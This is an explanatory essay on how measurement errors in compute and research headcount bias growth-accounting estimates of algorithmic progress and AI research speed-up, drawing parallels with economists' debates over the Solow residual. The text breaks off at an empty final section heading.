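# How measurement error in compute and headcount biases AI progress attribution

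## Splitting AI progress into compute, people and a residual

AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power every year and get more out of each unit of it through better model designs, training methods and data. To separate these contributions, researchers use growth accounting, a method from economics. They take the growth of an output and subtract the part that the measured inputs explain. The remainder is called the residual, or the Solow residual when the output is a country's production. Studies of AI use the capability of the best models as the output, and computing power and research staff as the main inputs. They have usually credited the residual to better algorithms, and some recent studies credit part of it to AI systems that help with the research.

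The residual is the progress left over after accounting for measured growth in compute and headcount, so errors in those measurements end up in it. If compute grew faster in some year than the records show, algorithmic progress that year will look faster than it was. The question is which input errors raise the residual, which lower it and which cancel out.

### The effective-compute equation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a released model. It grows exponentially, so researchers use its natural logarithm, c, and the yearly growth of that logarithm, g_C. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

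Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Its yearly log growth, g_A, is the rate of algorithmic progress. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

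Multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and the result is effective compute. A developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient can train a model as good as one that would have taken twelve times the compute under the old methods. The link to capability is then a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

capability = constant + β(c + log algorithmic efficiency) + noise

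Here β is the return to compute, the gain in measured capability from one unit of log training compute (a 2.7-fold increase) with algorithms held fixed. The noise covers luck in training and errors in the capability score. Rearranged for growth over a year, the equation gives the residual:

g_A = (yearly gain in capability ÷ β) − g_C

Suppose the best models gain 16 points a year on some capability index, and β is 6.5 points, roughly the value that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's work. Dividing 16 by 6.5 gives about 2.5 log units, or a 12-fold rise in effective compute. If training compute grew 4-fold, the residual is 12 ÷ 4, or 3-fold. In logs, compute accounts for 56 percent of the growth and algorithms for 44 percent. Of these numbers, only the 16-point gain and the 4-fold growth in compute are close to observations. Using Epoch AI's 5-fold figure for compute growth instead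 lowers the residual to 2.4-fold, even though the models are the same.

The residual comes out too high if the records understate the growth of compute, and too low if they overstate it. A constant proportional error, such as every model using 30 percent more compute than recorded, changes neither the growth rate nor the residual.

The equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter illustrates this with a plot of capability against training compute, where a better algorithm shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. The essay also cites evidence that the slope does change, from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient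 as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who trains a larger Transformer therefore gets an efficiency gain that the equation counts as algorithmic progress, even without any new invention. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the scale of current models, so it is still unclear how much of the residual comes from this effect.

The residual also includes better data. In distillation, for instance, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The essay's author suspects that most of what the literature calls algorithmic progress is really an improvement in data. "Algorithmic progress" is still the standard name for the residual, but it covers everything that raises capability at a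 given amount of training compute.

### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fits them so that the difference between them predicts the model's score on that benchmark.

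Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common yardstick for developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn such things as solving science problems and writing code during this stage.

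Measuring progress by loss rather than by benchmarks can change the residual a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published losses hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was already 1.05 units above GPT-4, about two years of progress at the pace they found for the best models. An analyst who used loss would find almost no gain in effective compute over that period, while one who used benchmarks would find a large gain and have to attribute it to something. Neither would be wrong, because a residual calculated from loss covers only pretraining.

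The units of the index, by contrast, are arbitrary. Doubling every score would also double β, leaving the quotient in the formula unchanged.

### Finding the return to compute

An analyst can do without β by choosing one level of capability, listing the models that reach it, and measuring how fast the compute they need falls from year to year. This method follows directly from the definition of algorithmic efficiency. But few models sit at any one level, and the Epoch AI essay mentions implausibly steep slopes from such exercises, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

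Some studies that use the equation fix β in advance. Ho and colleagues estimated it first, from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, the algorithms and data are the same and only compute differs, so the slope of capability against log compute is β. The three slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. The researchers then subtracted the contribution of compute from the leading models' scores and found that the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by 0.168 converts this to about 1.77 log units of compute, or a 6-fold gain in efficiency each year.

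Estimates around that central figure vary widely, from about 4-fold a year with the LLaMA 2 slope to about 20-fold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. When β is small, even a modest gain in capability corresponds to a large increase in effective compute. The growth of training compute doesn't change with β, so the residual has to account for the difference. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to drop it.

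The alternative is to estimate β and the residual together by regressing capability on log compute and release date across many models. The coefficient on log compute is β, and the coefficient on date divided by β is g_A. This uses far more models than a few families can supply, but newer models have nearly always had more compute as well, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute and date. If log compute rose exactly linearly with date, any split between them would fit equally well. Ho and colleagues used model families to get around this problem.

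Input errors also do more damage in a joint fit, because a wrong compute figure affects the residual through both the subtraction and the estimate of β. When β comes from elsewhere, the error affects only the subtraction.

Joint fits need further assumptions, which can matter as much as the data. In an earlier paper, the essay's author assumed that the quality of algorithms depended only on the date, so that all developers had equally good methods at any moment. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and the essay's author concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Estimates from the pretraining studies collected in the essay range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's guess, which includes later stages of training, is 10-fold a year,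 with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### People, experiments and AI assistance

Algorithms improve when researchers have ideas and test them. The tests need research compute (written K), which is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments and other research, excluding the training runs of released models. Research compute is far larger than the compute used for those runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Laboratories now add a third input, AI systems that write code, run experiments and propose changes.

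A second layer of accounting treats algorithmic progress, the residual of the first layer, as an output whose inputs are researchers, research compute and AI assistance. It aims to estimate the AI speed-up factor, S, which is how many times faster research advances because of AI assistance, with human effort and research compute held fixed. Outsiders have very little direct evidence on S. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for their own research. Analysts therefore estimate AI's contribution as a second residual. They take the growth of algorithmic efficiency, subtract what researchers and research compute would have achieved without AI, and credit AI with the rest.

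To extend the earlier example, suppose effective compute grew 12-fold last year and 24-fold this year, while recorded training compute grew 4-fold in both years. The residual rises from 3-fold to 6-fold, which is 1.6 times as fast in log terms. If researchers and research compute alone would have kept progress at 3-fold, S is 1.6. But if training compute actually grew 8-fold this year, the residual is still 3-fold, S is 1, and AI has not sped up progress. An unrecorded burst of hiring or of spending on experiments would also inflate S, but would not change the first residual.

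Errors also grow as they pass through the calculation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a case in which capability advances twice as fast while training compute grows at its old pace. Algorithms must then supply all of the extra growth, so algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens that range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. Assuming that labour and experiments matter about equally, she then squares the range and concludes that researchers get 4 to 9 times as much done. The arithmetic is sound given its premises, but it also magnifies any error in the initial figure.

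### Why the size of the residual matters

AI progress has sped up on several measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Possible causes include AI assistance, faster growth of inputs, and changes of method such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the speed-up it found to reasoning models.

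This split matters to forecasters because AI that speeds up AI research could make progress accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this based on the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They put both at 3-fold a year, so the return is 1. At 6.5 ECI points per log unit of compute, progress would then keep accelerating, with no growth in staff or compute, if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is only 9 percent.

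That verdict depends heavily on the first residual. If the residual is 10-fold, as in the Epoch AI essay, rather than 3-fold, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the same 9 percent would clear. Undercounting growth in research effort has the opposite effect, making the threshold look too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than 3-fold, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

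Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, now uses the same subtraction in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when capability advances at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from that report.

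## What economists learned from mismeasuring the Solow residual

Economists have been making the same subtraction for whole countries since the 1950s, and correcting it for almost as long. In one famous case, better measurement of capital and labour seemed to cut US productivity growth from 1.60 to 0.10 percent a year. A critic then argued that the most important of these corrections was a mistake. Both the original errors and the faulty correction have close parallels in the study of AI progress.

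### Solow's formula

Suppose a country's output depends on its capital (machines, buildings, land and stocks of goods), its labour, and how efficiently it uses them. A 1 percent rise in capital raises output by some fraction of 1 percent, called the output elasticity of capital. Labour has its own elasticity. Output growth is then capital growth times capital's elasticity, plus labour growth times labour's elasticity, plus efficiency growth.

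Nobody can observe the elasticities directly, but in 1957 the American economist Robert Solow found a way round this. If employers pay for each input according to what one more unit of it would produce, its elasticity equals its share of national income, and national accounts record those shares. So:

residual = output growth − (capital's income share × capital growth) − (labour's income share × labour growth)

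*Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) cites official statistics showing that the output of US private business grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1996, while its capital services grew by 3.7 percent and its labour input by 1.4 percent. About a third of income went to capital, so the two inputs together contributed 2.2 percentage points of annual growth, leaving a residual of 1.2 points.

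Using income shares to measure elasticities depends on competitive prices. Firms with market power charge more than marginal cost, which makes the shares a poor guide. Even so, the shares give economists weights that they don't have to estimate from the growth data. AI researchers have no such prices and must estimate the return to compute from the models themselves.

Baily (2023) reports that when Solow applied his formula to the United States, the residual accounted for about 80 percent of the growth in labour productivity, and increases in capital per worker accounted for the rest. Several other economists had reached similar results shortly before. According to Griliches (1994), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, they found such large residuals embarrassing, and in 1956 Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". Economists nevertheless came to use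 the residual as a measure of technical change.

The Solow residual includes innovations in technology and organisation, but Hulten points out that it also includes measurement errors, missing inputs and the effects of wrong assumptions. These might cancel out if they were random, so the danger is an error that goes in the same direction year after year.

Even a perfectly measured residual would not capture all technical progress. Firms spend money on research staff and equipment, which the accounts already count as inputs. If research earns only an ordinary return on that spending, it adds nothing to the residual, however useful the inventions are.

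### Correcting the inputs one at a time

In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Jorgenson and Griliches proposed that accurate measurement would make the residual almost disappear. They began with simple figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965, measuring labour as the number of people at work and capital as the stock of land, buildings, equipment and inventories. They then corrected these figures in five steps.

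| Estimate, with corrections added in turn | Output growth | Input growth | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting figures | 3.49 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Goods and inputs combined by current value | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Better prices for capital goods | 3.59 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| Hours of use instead of stocks | 3.59 | 2.57 | 0.96 |
| Capital weighted by rental value | 3.59 | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| Labour weighted by pay | 3.59 | 3.47 | 0.10 |

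All figures are in percent a year. Rounding explains why output growth minus input growth doesn't always equal the residual.

**Aggregation.** The starting figures added up different goods and inputs at the prices of a single year. Jorgenson and Griliches instead averaged their growth rates, weighting each by its current share of total value. This lowered the residual, mainly by lowering output growth, while input growth hardly changed.

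**Prices of capital goods.** Statisticians calculate the quantity of capital goods by dividing the dollars firms invest by a price index. For most structures, the official indexes followed the cost of wages and materials instead of the price of the finished structure. When builders become more productive, costs rise faster than prices, so dividing by a cost index understates growth in the quantity of structures. The official index for roads was an exception, but a study of highways shows how far costs and prices can diverge. From 1947 to 1959, input costs rose by 67 percent, while the price of construction rose by only 22 percent. Jorgenson and Griliches switched to an index of finished prices for structures. For industrial equipment, they used the price index for consumer durables, which had risen more slowly than the official equipment index.

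These were large changes to the price data, yet the residual fell only from 1.49 to 1.41. A machine is part of output in the year when somebody builds it and part of the capital input afterwards, so undercounting machines lowers the growth of both. If investment and the price error each grow at a steady rate, the net effect is:

error in the residual = yearly growth of the price error × (capital's share of input − investment's share of output)

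Capital's share was the larger of the two throughout the period, so the price error inflated the residual, but its effect on output cancelled most of its effect on inputs.

A machine that runs two shifts a day does more work than one that runs a single shift, so Jorgenson and Griliches tried to measure hours of use. For workers, they used hours worked, with an allowance for the greater intensity of work in a shorter week. For capital, they compared the electricity that factory motors consumed with what the motors would have consumed running continuously. In the data appendix, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reprinted in 1972, this ratio rises from 21.6 percent in 1954 to 24.0 percent in 1962. Jorgenson and Griliches assumed that use of all other capital had grown at the same rate as use of factory machinery. With these adjustments, the residual fell from 1.41 to 0.96.

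**Capital services.** Adding up capital by purchase price gives too little weight to equipment and too much to land. Equipment wears out, so a dollar's worth of it has to earn more each year than a dollar's worth of land. Ignoring taxes and changes in asset prices, if investors require a 10 percent return and a machine loses 12 percent of its value each year, a $100 machine must earn $22 a year, while $100 of land need earn only $10. Since the stock of equipment was growing and the stock of land was not, weighting by purchase price understated the growth of capital input. Weighting assets by these required yearly earnings, or rental value, reduced the residual from 0.96 to 0.58.

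The earlier figures counted every hour of work equally, much as a headcount of AI researchers counts every researcher equally. Jorgenson and Griliches instead grouped male workers by schooling and weighted each group by its relative pay. In 1963, men with at least five years of college earned 1.73 times the average, and men with no more than four years of elementary school earned 0.41 times the average. As the workforce became better educated, labour input per hour rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percent a year. Counting this increase reduced the residual from 0.58 to 0.10.

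After the corrections, growth in inputs explained 96.7 percent of the growth in output, compared with 52.4 percent before. This result was partly due to the choice of years. When Jorgenson and Griliches began in 1953 instead of 1945, the same corrections reduced the residual from 2.12 to 0.72 percent a year, leaving about a third of it.

They thought societies build up knowledge at a cost, as they do machinery, and earn a similar return on it. They took the small residual as a sign that little growth had been free, not that new knowledge was unimportant.

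### Denison's objection to the utilisation correction

Edward Denison, an economist at the Brookings Institution, had estimated productivity growth at 1.37 percent a year for 1950 to 1962. His *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969) examined why this was so much higher than the estimate by Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches. After he matched the years and the definition of output, his figure was 1.38 percent and theirs was 0.30 percent. More than half of the gap came from their adjustment for capital utilisation, which had lowered their residual by 0.58 percentage points.

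The electricity data covered only motor-driven machinery in factories. By Denison's estimate, this machinery made up at most 1.4 percent of the economy's total input, and correcting for it alone would have lowered the residual by about 0.03 points. Jorgenson and Griliches had applied the factory trend to all capital and land, which had a weight of 36 percent and included offices, houses and farms. Denison questioned the implication that farmland was in use for more hours than before.

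He also doubted the trend in machine use within factories. For the years up to 1954, Jorgenson and Griliches had used the average growth since 1939, a depression year when much equipment stood idle. Their method gave growth of 1.60 percent a year for 1950 to 1962. A comparison of 1929 with 1962 gave 1.16 percent.

Denison argued that running equipment for longer need not mean more capital input, even if hours are measured perfectly. He imagined two industries with $1 million of equipment each. One runs its machines for 120 hours a week and the other for 40, but both earn a 10 percent return, so a dollar of equipment contributes equally in each. If $500,000 of equipment moves from the second industry to the first, its contribution to output does not change. But total machine hours rise by 25 percent, and the Jorgenson-Griliches method would record the same increase in equipment input.

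Hours of use can also rise because firms buy more reliable machines. These cost more, so the capital stock already reflects the improvement, and correcting for utilisation would count it twice. Hours may also rise because managers learn to schedule work better, which is a real gain in productivity. Denison preferred to leave that gain in the residual, but he thought it mattered little where an analyst put it as long as readers could see it. The same classification question arises when an AI laboratory learns to keep its chips busier.

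Jorgenson and Griliches published a reply in 1972. BEA's *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021) describes the reply as moving towards Denison's position, with revised estimates that attributed much more of growth to productivity. The two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital. Without the disputed correction, the original residual for 1950 to 1962 rises from 0.30 to 0.88 percent a year, almost two-thirds of Denison's figure.

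Denison could not explain the whole gap between the two estimates either. His reconciliation left 0.33 points of "other differences", which he calculated as a residual.

### Idle machines and the business cycle

The electricity correction covered only the long-run trend in machine use, not the swings between boom and recession. In a recession, firms leave machines idle, but their capital stock hardly changes. If capital has a one-third share of income and firms idle a tenth of their machines, the residual falls by about 3 points even though technology hasn't changed, and it recovers when demand does.

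Even after all their corrections, Jorgenson and Griliches found that productivity fell by nine percent from the 1945 peak to the 1958 trough. They named better yearly data on utilisation as a top priority for further work. Denison showed that their residual grew by 0.01 percent a year from 1950 to 1961 and by 2.01 percent a year from 1961 to 1965. He thought the business cycle explained part of the difference.

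Ernst Berndt and Melvyn Fuss proposed a different solution in 1986. They left the capital stock as it was and changed its weight, basing it on the income that capital actually earned each year. Idle machines earn little, so in theory this weight allows for low demand. In practice, according to Hulten, the residual still rose and fell with the business cycle. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and other economists later studied the swings in utilisation as a separate subject.

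These swings also make it hard to tell when a trend has changed. Hulten reports that the residual for US private business fell from 2.1 percent a year in 1948–1973 to 0.3 percent in 1973–1996. Yet economists could not agree whether the slowdown had begun in the late 1960s or the early 1970s, and none of their explanations won general acceptance. They had decades of data, whereas the recent acceleration in AI covers only a few years, so a temporary change in how intensively laboratories use their staff and chips could easily look like a new trend.

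### Investment that the accounts leave out

Firms also invest in things that are hard to count, such as software, training, new ways of organising work, and research and development. Hulten explains that a firm does much of its research and development for its own use, so no market sets a price on the resulting knowledge and no separate income shows what it is worth. Economists therefore know neither how much of this capital there is nor how much weight to give it.

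Leaving such investment out first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year and moves some of its staff from production to redesigning the business around new computers. Output falls to 98 units. The accounts include these employees' wages but not the value of their redesign work, so measured productivity falls by 2 percent.

After five years the staff finish the redesign and return to production, which restores the lost 2 units a year. The redesign cost 10 units in all and now yields an extra 1.5 units a year. Recorded output rises from 98 to 101.5 with no recorded increase in inputs, so measured productivity jumps by 3.6 percent, though the firm is actually earning a 15 percent return on its investment in the redesign.

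Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a graph that dips before it climbs. It arises because investment is an output when firms make it and an input when they use it, which also complicated the price correction of Jorgenson and Griliches. The errors in measured output and measured input cancel only if they occur at the same time and have equal weight, and with a new technology they may be years apart.

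AI laboratories make similar investments when their staff build datasets, tests and internal tools. If these improve a later generation of models, a calculation that leaves them out will show too little progress while the work is under way and too much afterwards.

### East Asia's growth

From the 1960s to the 1990s, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew so fast that many observers called it a miracle. In studies published in 1992 and 1995, Alwyn Young measured their inputs carefully and found that most of the growth came from more capital and labour. Several other economists reached the same conclusion. In 1994, Paul Krugman drew the pessimistic lesson that growth that depends on adding capital must eventually slow, because additional capital brings diminishing returns.

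Economists then disputed what the residual means as well as how large it is. When a country adopts better technology, its output rises, and people save and invest part of the increase. Solow's formula attributes the growth from that added capital to capital, even though better technology prompted the investment. Hulten gives the example of an economy in steady growth where technology makes workers 6 percent more productive each year and capital receives a third of income. The formula attributes 2 points of growth to capital and 4 to productivity, although output per worker would not have grown at all without the new technology.

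An alternative measure counts capital as an independent source of growth only when it grows faster than output. For Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and about 1990, the residual accounts for about a third of output growth by the usual measure and nearly half by the alternative. An earlier calculation by Hulten for the United States from 1948 to 1966 raised the share due to technical change from 34 to 64 percent.

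Both measures are valid. The usual residual shows how much more a country can produce with the same inputs. The alternative also counts the investment that new technology brings about. AI progress can be divided in either way too. If better algorithms lead developers to spend more on compute, the standard method attributes the gains from the extra compute to spending, even though the algorithms partly caused that spending.

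### Errors in output

Output statistics can mislead as badly as input statistics, especially when products improve quickly. Until 1986, the US national accounts treated the price of computers as constant, so a machine that cost the same as last year's model but ran twice as fast counted as the same amount of output. In 1986, the Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced a quality-adjusted price index, which showed computer prices falling by about 15 percent a year or more. Griliches reports that this change produced about a third of the apparent recovery in US manufacturing productivity in the 1980s.

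The new index was better than the old one, but BEA had corrected only one product. Computer makers buy many semiconductors, which were also improving rapidly, and the accounts made no similar adjustment for them. The computer industry's measured output now grew much faster but its measured inputs did not, so the statistics overstated its productivity growth.

Measurement error also distorted estimates of the return on research. Griliches compared productivity growth with research spending across 143 manufacturing industries for 1978 to 1989. He estimated an extra return on research of 30 percent with the computer industry included and 12 percent without it. After he made rough corrections to the figures for computers, electronic components and medicines, the estimates rose to 46 percent with the computer industry and 35 percent without it, so the result depended less on that one industry.

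Small errors in prices can also build up over time. In 1996, an official commission estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year because it missed improvements in quality. Hulten calculated that if every price index had contained this error since 1774, average American income in that year would have been an implausibly low $202 at 1992 prices, instead of $765.

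### The direction of the errors

Errors in national accounts follow the same rule as errors in compute records. Jorgenson and Griliches explain that overstating the growth of an input lowers the residual. Overstating the growth of output raises it. Omitting a growing input makes the residual too large, by an amount that depends on the input's weight. If statisticians miss 1 point of labour growth and labour receives two-thirds of income, the residual is about 0.67 points too high.

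A correction also needs evidence from outside the residual. Otherwise, an analyst could eliminate the residual by definition, by assuming that machines had improved by exactly enough to explain all productivity growth. Jorgenson and Griliches therefore accept quality adjustments only when independent data, such as wages or rents, support them. They had such evidence for their own utilisation correction in the case of factory motors, but they extended the correction far beyond what that evidence covered.

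Even an accurate residual can have several causes. Hulten describes a 1981 study of the US electrical machinery industry by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri, who found a residual of 1.99 percent a year for 1960 to 1980. They attributed 42 percent of it to economies of scale, 35 percent to innovation and 21 percent to the cost of adjusting inputs, leaving 2 percent unexplained. A simple calculation would have credited the whole residual to technology, even though scale contributed more than innovation. In AI, the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scale may inflate estimates of algorithmic progress in the same way.

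Economists kept looking for causes that might account for the whole residual, including research spending, economies of scale and improvements built into new machines. In 1994 Griliches judged that each had a real effect but none was large enough. By then he no longer expected better measurement to account for the whole residual either. He described a consensus that measurement errors might be a significant part of the residual but could not explain all of it.

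## How errors in compute growth pass into the residual

National accounts multiply an error in an input's growth by that input's income share, which shrinks it, and a matching error in output may cancel part of what remains. In AI progress accounting, an error in compute growth passes into the residual in full. Compute has a weight of one because analysts express algorithmic progress as an equivalent amount of training compute. Capability scores come from tests, so they contain no matching error to offset the one in compute.

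Suppose an analyst knows the return to compute, β. True training compute grows at g_C, but recorded compute grows at g_C + δ. The extra term δ is the drift, the yearly rate at which the log error in the records grows. Then:

residual = (yearly gain in capability ÷ β) − (g_C + δ) = g_A − δ

An error in measured compute growth produces an equal and opposite error in the residual. If the records overstate yearly compute growth by a factor of 1.2, the residual is too low by the same factor. The error in the residual does not depend on β, so a better estimate of β would not reduce it.

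*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this subtraction with METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 1.19 log units a year. The paper estimates β at 0.454, so effective compute grew by about 2.6 log units, or 14-fold, a year. Its residual is 3.5-fold, which implies that recorded training compute grew about 3.9-fold. Algorithmic progress would be only 2.7-fold if training compute really grew 5-fold, and 4.6-fold if it grew 3-fold.

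Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the models in their data and drawing new values of β. Resampling measures how much the answer depends on which models are in the sample, but it doesn't account for a drift that affects all the recent models together, so the true uncertainty is wider.

### Level errors and drift

A constant proportional error adds the same amount to the logarithm of every estimate, so it drops out of the growth rate. Whether an error is constant can depend on a single assumption. To build a series for OpenAI's research and development compute, Whitfill and colleagues converted dollars into FLOP, which meant guessing which chips the company used, what they cost and how fully it used them. Suppose an analyst assumes that chips run at 35 percent of their maximum speed every year. If the true figure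 is always 25 percent, every estimate is 40 percent too high, but the growth rate is still right. If utilisation instead rises from 30 to 40 percent over four years, the estimates understate compute growth by 7 percentage points a year and overstate the residual by the same amount.

Random errors in compute do little harm as long as the analyst takes β from a separate source. The analyst can then calculate each model's algorithmic efficiency and fit a trend line against release date. Errors unrelated to release date scatter the points around the line but don't change its slope on average.

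Selecting models by their apparent efficiency can turn random errors into a bias. As an alternative to their main estimate, Ho and colleagues tracked the models that appeared to have the best algorithms at each date, judged by capability after subtracting the contribution of compute. This favours models whose recorded compute is too low. If the errors stay the same size, they inflate apparent efficiency by about the same amount every year and barely affect the trend. If the errors grow, they also inflate the estimated rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, so the errors may have grown. The alternative estimate was 9-fold progress a year, compared with 6-fold in the main estimate, although real differences between developers could also explain the gap.

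Suppose compute estimates drift from correct in 2023 to 4 times too high in 2026, while algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year, or 216-fold over the three years. The calculated increase in efficiency would be a quarter of that, 54-fold, or 3.8-fold a year.

An error at the endpoint distorts annual growth more when the period is shorter. The same fourfold error would give growth of 4.8-fold a year over six years, but 1.5-fold over a single year. Anyone looking for a recent acceleration has to use short periods, so their estimates are especially sensitive to these errors.

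### Differences and ratios

Analysts who distrust the rate itself may still hope to detect a change in it. A steady drift cancels if they subtract one period's residual from the other's:

(later g_A − δ) − (earlier g_A − δ) = later g_A − earlier g_A

The error doesn't cancel if analysts divide. In the table, true algorithmic progress speeds up from 3-fold to 6-fold a year, and the records contain the same drift in both periods. Log rates are in brackets.

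| Yearly growth of recorded compute | Earlier residual | Later residual | Difference in logs | Ratio of logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 3-fold (1.10) | 6-fold (1.79) | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| Too high by a factor of 1.5 | 2-fold (0.69) | 4-fold (1.39) | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Too low by a factor of 1.5 | 4.5-fold (1.50) | 9-fold (2.20) | 0.69 | 1.46 |

When analysts calculate the AI speed-up factor, S, as the ratio of two residuals, overstating compute growth by the same amount in both exaggerates S, and understating it shrinks S. The same real change could therefore give an S of 1.5 or 2.0, depending on the size of that constant error.

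An error in compute growth distorts the ratio of two periods' residuals most when the earlier residual is small, because the error is then a large part of the divisor. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.352 capability units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. Dividing by their β of 0.168 gives 2.1 and 4.1 log units of effective compute a year. If training compute grew 4-fold a year in both periods, algorithmic progress became 3.8 times as fast. If training compute grew 5-fold, algorithmic progress became 5.1 times as fast. Both growth rates are within the published range. The difference between the two residuals is 2.0 log units in either case.

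Errors in compute growth don't affect ratios of capability growth, because those ratios involve no compute figures. For example, the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and their co-author reported is a ratio of two slopes in pretraining loss, 0.156 a year and 0.022 a year. Compute errors matter only when someone tries to divide the improvement between compute and algorithms.

### Changes in drift

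When the drift changes, the change in the residual is also wrong, because it equals the true change in algorithmic progress minus the change in drift.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress contributes another 4-fold, effective compute grows 18-fold a year. If developers then disclose less, recorded compute growth might fall to 3-fold while the true rates stay the same. The residual would rise from 4-fold to 6-fold (18 divided by 3), and algorithmic progress would appear 1.29 times as fast in log terms.

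A false acceleration like this lasts only as long as the records keep falling further behind true compute. For it to last three years, they would have to capture 67 percent of true compute after one year, 44 percent after two and 30 percent after three. If they fell to 67 percent and stayed there, the residual would be 6-fold for one year and then return to 4-fold. If disclosure later recovered in a single year, recorded compute would grow 6.75-fold in that year and the residual would drop to 2.7-fold, falsely suggesting a slowdown.

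### Using the wrong return to compute

A wrong β distorts the estimated growth of effective compute before the analyst subtracts anything:

error in the residual = (true β ÷ assumed β − 1) × (g_C + g_A)

The second bracket is the total growth of effective compute, including the part that came from more compute, so a modest error in β can cause a large error in the residual. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, 4-fold from compute and 3-fold from algorithms. If the analyst's β is 20 percent too low, they calculate 22-fold growth in effective compute and a residual of 5.6-fold. With a β 20 percent too high, the residual is 2-fold.

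Unlike a steady drift, a wrong β doesn't cancel when two periods are compared, and it can make a change in compute growth look like a change in algorithmic progress. If compute is measured perfectly and its growth slows from 4.5-fold to 3-fold a year while algorithms keep improving 4-fold a year, a β that is 20 percent too low gives residuals of 8.2-fold and then 7.4-fold, so algorithmic progress appears to slow down.

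β may itself change as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and saw some levelling off among the largest models. Letting the return fall with scale improved the fit slightly, raising the share of variation explained from 94.9 to 97.2 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think a constant return is a fair approximation, because capability has risen almost in a straight line with log compute over many orders of magnitude. If the return does fall, a β estimated from smaller models is too high for the newest ones. The residual would then be too low, and the gap would widen as compute grew.

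### Leaving out an input

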